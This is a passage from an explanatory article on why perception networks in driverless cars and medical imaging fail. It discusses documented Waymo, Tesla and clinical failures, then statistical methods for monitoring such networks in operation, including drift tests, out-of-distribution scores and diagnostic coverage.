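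The network classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. In one group of errors, it had wrongly estimated the birds to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, as were all the medium-sized birds in front of a lake. The background contributed to these errors only in combination with the wrong size estimate.

The method also separates these errors from cases in which every important estimate is right but the combination was rare in training. Those cases may need a different remedy. However, the method requires a network of this special design and labels for all the relevant properties, and a cause found in such a network may not apply to the network used in the car.

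Analysts can also use an AI model to judge the cause. In *CorrectAD* (2025), a model receives video from six cameras and judges whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision. It answers yes or no with a confidence score. The analysts don't change anything in the scene, so an answer of "weather" is a hypothesis to test in the next rerun, however high the confidence score.

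In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd point out that failures caused by out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data) are hard to distinguish from failures with other causes. Suppose a program flags 200 of 10,000 images as out-of-distribution. The network gets 12 of these wrong (6%), compared with 147 of the other 9,800 (1.5%). At a rate of 1.5%, it would have got 3 of the 200 wrong anyway. About 9 of the 12 errors may therefore come from unfamiliarity, but analysts can't tell which 9. If the flagged images are also darker than the rest, the number may be smaller, because darkness may have caused some of the errors.

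The calculation also depends on how the program separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Burton and Herd see no sufficiently precise definition of this distinction for a task like pedestrian detection. They recommend targeted experiments to test whether unfamiliar inputs cause the errors, and an estimate of how often such inputs occur in use.

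## What caused the errors in documented field failures?

The experiment most likely to reveal why a network failed is to rerun the same scene with one property changed. Outsiders can rarely do this for failures in a clinic or on a public road, so they depend on what researchers, manufacturers and investigators publish. Medical publications often include the network's output for every image, while driving reports usually include only what the vehicle did.

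### A pneumonia detector at a new hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested research networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

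The researchers suspected that the network was using the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so the hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, with no other information, gave a score of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of cases, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray.

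Zech and colleagues tested this suspicion with five training sets that differed only in how much more common pneumonia was at one hospital than at the other. Training on sets with extreme differences improved the network's score on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. They concluded that such differences between hospitals may confound a network's predictions, and that a test at the original hospitals can overstate how well the network will do elsewhere.

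This is good evidence of insufficient generalisation, because the Indiana images were undisturbed but came from a new source where the shortcut didn't work. The size of the drop is less certain. Only about 1% of the Indiana patients had pneumonia, so the score there could plausibly be from 0.75 to 0.89. The hospitals' labels also came from different procedures, which may explain part of the drop.

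### Eye screening in Thai clinics

That network was never used in patient care, but *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied one that nurses were using with patients. Google had developed it to detect eye damage caused by diabetes, and its sensitivity and specificity had both exceeded 90% in earlier tests on stored photographs.

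In the first six months at the Thai clinics, nurses submitted 1,838 photographs, and the system rejected 393 of them (21%). Few clinics had a room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and many pictures came out dim or blurred. The developers had set strict limits on image quality to avoid wrong diagnoses, and Beede and colleagues report that the system could reject a slightly blurred picture even when it could have made a strong prediction. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean another day off work.

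The evidence fits an insufficiency of specification better than insufficient robustness, because the quality limits suited well-equipped clinics and these clinics had ordinary rooms. Although poor lighting had degraded familiar kinds of images, the system handled poor images as its developers intended. The study doesn't report how often the network would have been wrong on the 393 photographs, and we would need that error rate to judge its robustness.

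### Poles, gates, floods and roadworks

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has documented several failures in recall reports. US manufacturers must file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect, even if a software update has already fixed it.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulled over in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) is unusual because it mentions an output from inside the software. According to the company, a collision of this kind required four conditions at once:

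- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole made the car keep its distance.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. If so, the car detected the pole but misjudged the harm of hitting it. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* reports that the alley's poles stood at street level inside yellow lines. Most poles stand behind a kerb, and a network trained mainly on those might well score street-level poles too low, so insufficient generalisation is the most likely explanation. This is a guess, because Waymo doesn't say what the training data contained or whether a network computes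 the score.

The map was a second cause, because it lacked the hard road edge that Waymo's specifications required near such poles. The company corrected both the software and the map in all 672 cars, so the absence of further collisions wouldn't show which correction mattered more.

Three later recall reports, all from Waymo, give less detail about what happened inside the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anybody. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns a flooded road, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones.

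| What the cars did | Waymo's explanation | Cause that this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hit chains and gates, 2022–2024 | how the software detected the object "or" how it responded | no conclusion |
| Drove into flood water on a 40 mph road, April 2026 | the car detected the water and slowed but did not stop | planning or specification |
| Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix, six times in April 2026 | the cars did not recognise the signs | perception, of an unknown kind |
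| Drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, seven cars in May 2026 | the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone | no conclusion |

The flood is the clearest of the four cases. Waymo's software had identified the water as potentially impassable, and the error came afterwards. Someone who saw only a video of the car driving into deep water would probably blame the network, since floods are rare in training data and reflections can confuse cameras. As an interim remedy, Waymo reduced the ODD, keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In May 2026, it was still developing a final remedy.

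The closure signs in Phoenix are the best candidate for an error caused by insufficient generalisation or insufficient robustness. Five of the six events happened on the same day, which suggests that something about the signs or their placement repeatedly misled the cars. Waymo doesn't mention dirt, glare or any other disturbance, so insufficient generalisation is the more plausible cause. But the closures were planned, and part of Waymo's remedy was to identify such closures better beforehand. With better advance information, the cars might have avoided the ramps even if they had failed to recognise the signs.

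NHTSA opened its Waymo investigation in May 2024 after reports of collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and of cars that appeared to disobey traffic controls. It closed the case in July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Voice of Nigeria's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions*. By then the agency had collected 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). Closing the case did not require the agency to decide whether a network had failed to detect a chain or the planning software had failed to act on the detection.

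### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Topka, director of the agency's defects office, later wrote to Waymo about 19 more incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented.

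Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the errors to a software change rather than to the cameras. According to the report, the cars had long had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls successful validation.

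On that account, the cause was an interaction in planning between a changed prediction method and an older rule. The predictions may have come from a network that generalised badly to buses at a stop, but the report doesn't discuss this. It also doesn't describe the tests that the August release had passed. Those tests evidently missed the problem, since Waymo discovered it through monitoring in the field.

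If the conflict between prediction and rule had been the only cause, the correction should have ended the incidents, but they continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that on 19 December 2025 a car slowed but didn't stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the remedy had been adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The agency also intends to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, so it evidently doesn't consider the first explanation complete.

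The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal accident investigator, describes one of the later incidents, including part of the car's decision process, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, all passenger cars, also passed the bus.

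The assistant made the decisive mistake, so the best-supported cause is supervision. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it has since begun looking into another incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Still, the question suggests that the software was unsure about flashing lights in good visibility. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin schools to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". It may have done so because it suspected that its training data covered too few kinds of bus lights, which would point to insufficient generalisation, but it may equally have been testing a network that it believed to be sound.

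### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. The system relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and eventually identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the results up to March 2026. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle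 ahead or never detected it.

The agency then moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA describes its findings as concerns about an alleged defect, so they are not final. The analysis was apparently still under way in October 2026, when Digital Trends described it in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

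Fog plays a different part in each of the two errors. For the software that detects vehicles, fog is a disturbance, because the car ahead is a familiar object and only its image has deteriorated. If a person could still make out that car in the recorded frames, insufficient robustness would be the natural explanation, at least for engineers who follow Burton and count weather as a disturbance. If low sun had completely obscured the car in the images, no network could have detected it, and the cause would be the choice of sensors or the decision to let FSD operate in such light.

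The software that warns the driver has to recognise fog and glare themselves. Missing them resembles missing an unfamiliar stop sign, and would be a case of insufficient generalisation if the training data had too few images of dust or low sun. But the network may instead have recognised the fog and given it a score just below the threshold for a warning, in which case developers could fix the problem just by lowering the threshold.

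Tesla supplied one piece of evidence that resembles a rerun. On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier, the company started work on an update to the warning software. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This suggests that better detection of poor visibility would have been relevant in those three crashes, and leaves the other six unexplained. However, "affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier warning to no crash at all.

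The intended conditions of use are just as unclear. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this and similar statements are accurate. A network that can't cope with fog has a functional insufficiency if fog is within the ODD. Otherwise, the main failure is that the system kept driving and the driver did not know to take over. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed one visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, changes that would matter even if every network had worked perfectly.

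Little is public about how Tesla tested this. NHTSA had to ask for validation results in poor visibility from before and after the removal of radar. It also had to ask what Tesla meant by "regressions", a measure that appears frequently in the company's internal documents. The evidence supports a combination of limited sensing and late warnings as the cause, but it isn't enough to distinguish insufficient generalisation from insufficient robustness.

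### Why public records rarely settle the cause

The US recall form has a field headed "Description of the cause", which is blank or marked "not reported" in all five Waymo reports. The companies describe the defect by what the vehicle did, and phrases such as "and/or" let them cover several mechanisms at once. This is enough for a recall, since a regulator has to establish that the vehicles are unsafe and that the remedy works.

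Crash reports can contain even less information. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes three fatal crashes in which Tesla's records listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In two of them, the car had stopped on a motorway before another vehicle hit it. Tesla had withheld the account of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the approved operating area. The stopped cars may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception error, or their drivers may have fallen ill or asleep. Hill and Parkinson raised the same concern about redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026).

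Sometimes it isn't even certain that the system was on. When a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, the driver said that FSD had been driving while he slept, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed this. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. Nobody can therefore calculate from these records how often FSD fails in fog.

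NHTSA's letter to Tesla gives a good idea of the evidence that an investigator would need:

| What NHTSA asked for | What it could help to decide |
|---|---|
| Number of images with fog, glare and dust in the training, validation and test sets | whether these conditions were rare in training, which would suggest insufficient generalisation |
| Greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | how much detection suffers from a disturbance, which bears on robustness |
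| Right and wrong decisions of the warning software, with its thresholds | whether it failed to recognise poor visibility or the developers set the threshold badly |
| Time from the first sign of poor visibility to detection, and from detection to the warning | whether a late warning began with perception or with later processing |
| Video and vehicle logs from each crash | whether the vehicle ahead was visible in the images at all |

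Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. Even complete answers would not replace retraining the network with more dusty scenes and running it on the recorded frames. Tesla may also ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential, so the agency could learn what caused the nine crashes without the public seeing the evidence.

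## How are the weaknesses measured during operation?

In a test, developers compare a network's output with a label. On the road there are no labels, so the software doesn't record a missed pedestrian as an error unless something else reveals it. Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. A hospital, for example, must wait two weeks to score a network that predicts death within 14 days. Engineers therefore measure other quantities that tend to change when a network starts making errors, and use labels only for small samples.

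### Drift in the inputs

A drift test compares recent inputs with inputs from the training source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number per image, such as its average brightness:

$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_p(z) - F_q(z)\right|$$

Here $F_p(z)$ is the share of training images with a value of at most $z$, and $F_q(z)$ is the share among recent images. If 40% of the training images but 55% of this week's images have a brightness below 90, $Z$ is at least 0.15. With 1,000 images in each batch, $Z$ would exceed 0.061 by chance only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

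Brightness misses most changes, and testing every pixel separately works badly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of condensing an image and got the best results from the classifier's own output. A network with ten classes gives ten probabilities per image. They ran one test on each and raised an alarm if any of the ten results had a probability below 0.05/10 of arising by chance. Dividing by ten keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or less. They then altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects and recorded how often the test detected the change:

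| Size of the shift | 10 recent images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A drift alarm mainly concerns generalisation, because it means the network is receiving inputs from a different source than in training. A dirty lens can also set one off. A drift test can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

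Many alarms are also caused by changes that do not harm the network's performance. Rabanser and colleagues' test detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes slanted differently, but the classifier performed well on both. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests which ignore the network's performance can lead developers to retrain it unnecessarily. Large fleets make such alarms more common, because with 100,000 images in each batch, the threshold for $Z$ drops from 0.061 to 0.006, and almost any change of season will exceed it. Video causes further false alarms because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, while the test assumes that images are independent.

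### Scores for a single input

A car approaching a junction can't wait for a batch of 1,000 images. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. Two common scores use the values $z_1, \ldots, z_C$ that a classifier calculates for its $C$ classes before turning them into probabilities:

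$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The score $s_{\max}$ is the network's confidence in its answer. Suppose a familiar sign produces the values 6, 2 and 1, and a strange object produces 2, −2 and −3. The confidence is 97.6% in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between the values. The energy score falls from 6.0 to 2.0, so it can show that the strange object activated every class weakly. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal values are from those typical of the training data.

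Uncertainty estimates instead measure how much the answer depends on details that training left open. In Monte Carlo dropout, the car runs the network $T$ times on the same image and switches off a different random part of it each time. If $p_t$ is the probability of "pedestrian" in run $t$, the average and the spread are

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - \bar{p})^2$$

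A large spread between the runs suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, so this measure too mostly concerns generalisation. The runs can all give the same wrong answer, since they come from one network and one set of data. Missed objects are a particular problem for any score attached to a detection because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, a detector that misses an object may produce no candidate detection to which a low confidence could be attached.

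### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that a monitor should detect errors, and that an unusual input is a poor substitute for one. The earlier example of a program that flags 200 of 10,000 images shows the difference:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input (flagged) | 188 needless alarms | 12 errors caught |
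| Familiar input (not flagged) | 9,653 images rightly accepted | 147 errors missed |

The program catches only 12 of 159 errors, or 7.5%, because familiar inputs are so much more common.

Guérin and colleagues also doubt that "unusual" has a clear meaning. When they brightened small photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the images shows at which step they leave the training distribution.

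In their main experiment, they combined three sets of ordinary images with 27 sets of unusual ones and tested two networks on each combination. They then simulated a perfect detector, which flags every unusual image and no ordinary one. Even where the unusual images showed classes unknown to the network, so that every answer was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It did worse on blurred, brightened or attacked images. The 7% figure depends on the ratio of unusual to ordinary images, which is likely to be less favourable on roads. If a network gets 5% of ordinary images and all unusual ones wrong, a perfect detector catches 95% of the errors when there are 10,000 images of each kind, but 17% when there are 10,000 ordinary images and 100 unusual ones.

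One reply is that detectors of unusual inputs were never meant to work alone. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the intended approach.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges are within the range of the training images.
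- A model-scope monitor checks whether values from the network's last layer are within the ranges it recorded for correct detections.

They tested these on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 20% |
| Model-scope | 10.6% | 20% |
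| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the share of errors they catch together is almost the sum of the shares they catch separately. But a monitor that rejected 40.8% of the images at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors. Only the model-scope monitor is clearly better than chance by itself, which supports Guérin and colleagues. Together the monitors also reject 39% of the images that the network processed correctly, which Dario and colleagues accept is too many for a safety-critical system.

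The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful on images with added noise, blur or fog. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relies on. Under the lightest noise, the out-of-distribution monitor still rejected nearly every image, although the network got 68% of them right. Dario and colleagues defend this as a precaution against conditions that should be rare. The precaution is reasonable for an aircraft whose pilot can take over, but much less reasonable for a driverless car that would have to stop in traffic.

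### Disagreement and accuracy without labels

Monitors can also look for inputs on which equally plausible versions of a network give different answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this to separate harmful drift from harmless drift. Their algorithm, D3M, has three steps:

1. Developers train a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs, from which they can draw alternative answers.
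2. They take many random batches of $m$ familiar images. For each batch, they draw $K$ sets of alternative answers $\hat{y}^{(k)}$, compare them with the network's normal answers $\bar{y}$, and record the largest disagreement:

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \ne \bar{y}_i\right\}$$

3. In use, they calculate $\phi$ for recent images and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values.

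If 95% of the familiar batches had a disagreement below 8% and this week's batch reaches 11%, the developers get an alarm without labelling any data. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on photographs, tissue images and hospital records. They report few false alarms for harmless shifts and detection rates comparable to those of other methods for harmful ones. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift. All the alternative answers also come from the same internal features, so if those features don't distinguish a poncho from a tarpaulin, the answers may agree but be wrong.

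Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. Burton suggests comparing the network's detections with radar. A strong radar echo with no matching detection would be evidence of an error, though the echo could also come from a metal drain cover.

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence over $m$ recent images:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_{\max}(x_i)$$

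This works if the network is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Developers can check that on familiar data, but it often stops being true after the inputs shift, which is when they need the estimate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on networks for tabular data, therefore combines a signal that estimates the loss of accuracy with one that confirms that the inputs have shifted.

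A few labels make such estimates much more dependable. Suppose the average confidence on 100,000 recent images implies an error rate of 2%. The developers label 1,000 of them at random. Confidence implies an error rate of 2.5% on these, but the true rate is 4%. They add the difference of 1.5 points to the first figure and get 3.5%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to continuous monitoring and raises an alarm only if there is enough evidence that

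$$\bar{R}_t > R_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\bar{R}_t$ is the running risk, $R_0$ the risk under normal conditions and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ the deterioration that the developers will tolerate. The test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. An ordinary 5% test repeated every day would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

### Instability as a sign of weak robustness

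None of these measurements shows directly whether a small disturbance would change the output. A car can find out by disturbing the image itself. It makes $K$ slightly altered copies $T_1(x), \ldots, T_K(x)$, for example by shifting or compressing the image, and calculates the share on which the answer changes:

$$I(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left\{f(T_k(x)) \ne f(x)\right\}$$

Guérin and colleagues cite a detector of adversarial attacks that works on this principle. An adversarial image is often close to a boundary between classes, so harmless changes to the image can undo the attack. An attacker who expects the check can look for a patch that evades it.

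The robustness certificates in Burton's sample analysis go further and guarantee that no disturbance below a certain size changes the answer. Randomised smoothing could produce them, but with 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames per second, the car would have to run the network 30,000 times a second. A network that consistently fails to detect someone in a pale poncho could still have a large certified radius.

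Neighbouring video frames differ only slightly, so video supplies small disturbances without anyone having to create them. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) bases a rule on this for a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. While a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector must report that person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one scenario, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, which broke the rule.

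The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. This high figure is partly due to Yang and Wang defining a failure as a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks. The rule also applies only to objects that the detector has at some point classified as pedestrians. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Flicker is therefore useful evidence of insufficient robustness, but it does not reveal steady errors caused by poor generalisation.

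### Diagnostic coverage

The share of errors that a runtime check catches is its diagnostic coverage. Burton defines it separately for each class of error $k$:

$$DC_k = \frac{\text{errors of class } k \text{ that the check detects}}{\text{all errors of class } k}$$

If errors of class $k$ occur at a rate $\lambda_k$ and a check detects a fraction $DC_k$ of them (its diagnostic coverage), the rate of undetected errors is $\lambda_k(1 - DC_k)$. For example, if a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the safety requirement allows one undetected miss per million pedestrians, the check must detect at least 99% of the misses.

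Engineers need at least 299 independent errors, all caught by the check, to be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 99%. If the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, they would have to examine about three million encounters to collect that many errors. Yang and Wang's 29 out of 31 gives a coverage of 93.5%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. They calculated an interval only for false alarms. None occurred in 100 ordinary scenarios, so the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario, or about two false alarms an hour if each scenario lasted a minute.

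Engineers can get more errors by provoking them in a simulator, as Yang and Wang did, but the measured coverage then depends on the mix of errors they provoke. For example, if a check catches 95% of brief misses and 10% of persistent ones, and 90% of the provoked errors are brief, the measured coverage would be 86.5%. If only half of the errors on the road are brief, the coverage there would be 52.5%.

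A field estimate requires labels for frames that the check did *not* flag. In a made-up fleet, a check flags 10,000 of a million recorded frames. Engineers label 1,000 random frames from each group:

| | Frames | Errors among 1,000 labelled frames | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2 | 1,980 |

The estimated coverage is 600 out of 2,580, or 23%. But two errors in 1,000 frames are compatible with a true rate from 0.02% to 0.7%, so the coverage could be anywhere from about 8% to 71%. Labelling more flagged frames would hardly narrow this range.

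### Keeping evidence for each situation

Coverage and error rates both vary with the conditions, so Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep separate records for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. Their method, published in August 2026, is intended for networks in shadow mode, where a network processes live data but its output doesn't control the vehicle. For a situation with $r$ correct outputs and $s$ errors, the estimated probability of a correct output and the remaining uncertainty are

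$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r + s + W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r + s + W}$$

where $a$ is the probability assumed before any data arrive (here 0.5) and $W$ is the weight of that assumption (here 2). If the car is only 80% sure that it is foggy, an error adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear air.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true rates over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to an object detector and 10,000 labelled road images. These are some of the results for people:

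| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The system has a serious weakness in fog at dawn and dusk that doesn't show in the overall figure. Recall in those conditions could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, based on 22 people. The range should be wider if several of them appeared in the same image, because the calculation treats them as independent.

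Assigning results to the right situation is critical when data are scarce. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-weather results into other situations to simulate a faulty weather classifier, and found that the ranking of situations stayed the same at realistic error rates. But the estimates can change a great deal. Misplacing just 1% of the clear daytime results under "foggy, dawn or dusk" would double the estimated recall there to 51%. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the method never discounts old evidence and can't cover situations that nobody has defined. The method also needs labels. Their images already had them, but a fleet in shadow mode would need another way to establish which outputs were right.

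In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (July 2025), Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance try to estimate how much confidence to place in a self-parking car's detector without waiting for the right answer. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and work back to the conditions that contribute to it, such as fog, low light or speed. They connect these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how uncertain the detector is according to Monte Carlo dropout. When the car's sensors detect rain or fog, the software updates the probability that the detector is working well enough ($q$) given this evidence ($e$), which is $\mathbb{P}(q \mid e) = \mathbb{P}(q, e)/\mathbb{P}(e)$.

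In a demonstration in the CARLA simulator with changing weather, the software produced a confidence value as the car drove. These values were not compared with the detector's actual errors, so it is unknown whether a value of 0.9 means that the detector is right nine times out of ten. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. Rules learned from simulation also need checking. In one published example, the learned operational design domain includes driving in heavy rain at more than 57 km/h when visibility is below 2.6 kilometres, but excludes it when visibility is better.

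### From field data to new tests

Shadow mode can also compare a new version of a network with the old one, with little labelling. Both process the same frames, and developers need to label only those on which the two disagree. Suppose they give different yes-or-no answers on 2,000 of a million frames, and labelling shows that the new version is right on 1,300 of these. The old version is right on the other 700, so the new one makes 600 fewer errors per million frames. This comparison doesn't detect errors that both versions make, so it measures the improvement but not the total error rate.

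To estimate the error rate as well, developers need a random component in what they label. A fleet that uploads only flagged frames will collect many examples of weaknesses that its monitors can already detect. Developers can label flagged frames more often than others, provided that they record each frame's probability of selection $\pi_i$ and weight the errors accordingly:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{errors}} = \sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

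Here $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If one in ten flagged frames and one in 1,000 others are labelled, an error found in an unflagged frame counts as 1,000 errors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a program most easily distinguishes from the training data. If the network does badly on those images, the drift is probably harmful, although the results overstate how much it reduces accuracy on average.

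Confirmed errors become new training data, test cases or monitoring rules. Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. Developers can check this in a simulator, where they know what each object is, but not on the road. The car could instead check that an object tracked as a pedestrian is not classified as a statue in the next frame.

After retraining, developers have to repeat the earlier tests, since a network that has improved in fog may have become worse at night. They also have to retest the monitors, because the ranges of internal values that Dario and colleagues' model-scope monitor stores, and the disagreement rates that D3M records, describe the old network and may be meaningless for the new one. Field results for the old version may not apply to the new one either, so CUBICS would have to restart its counts for each situation or at least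 give the old counts much less weight. Developers should also keep some newly labelled field data out of training, because a network trained on every confirmed error may pass all the old cases and still fail on similar scenes.

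## When do test results justify deployment?

No network gets every answer right on a task like driving, so engineers need a rule for how often is often enough. Burton calls a network acceptably safe if

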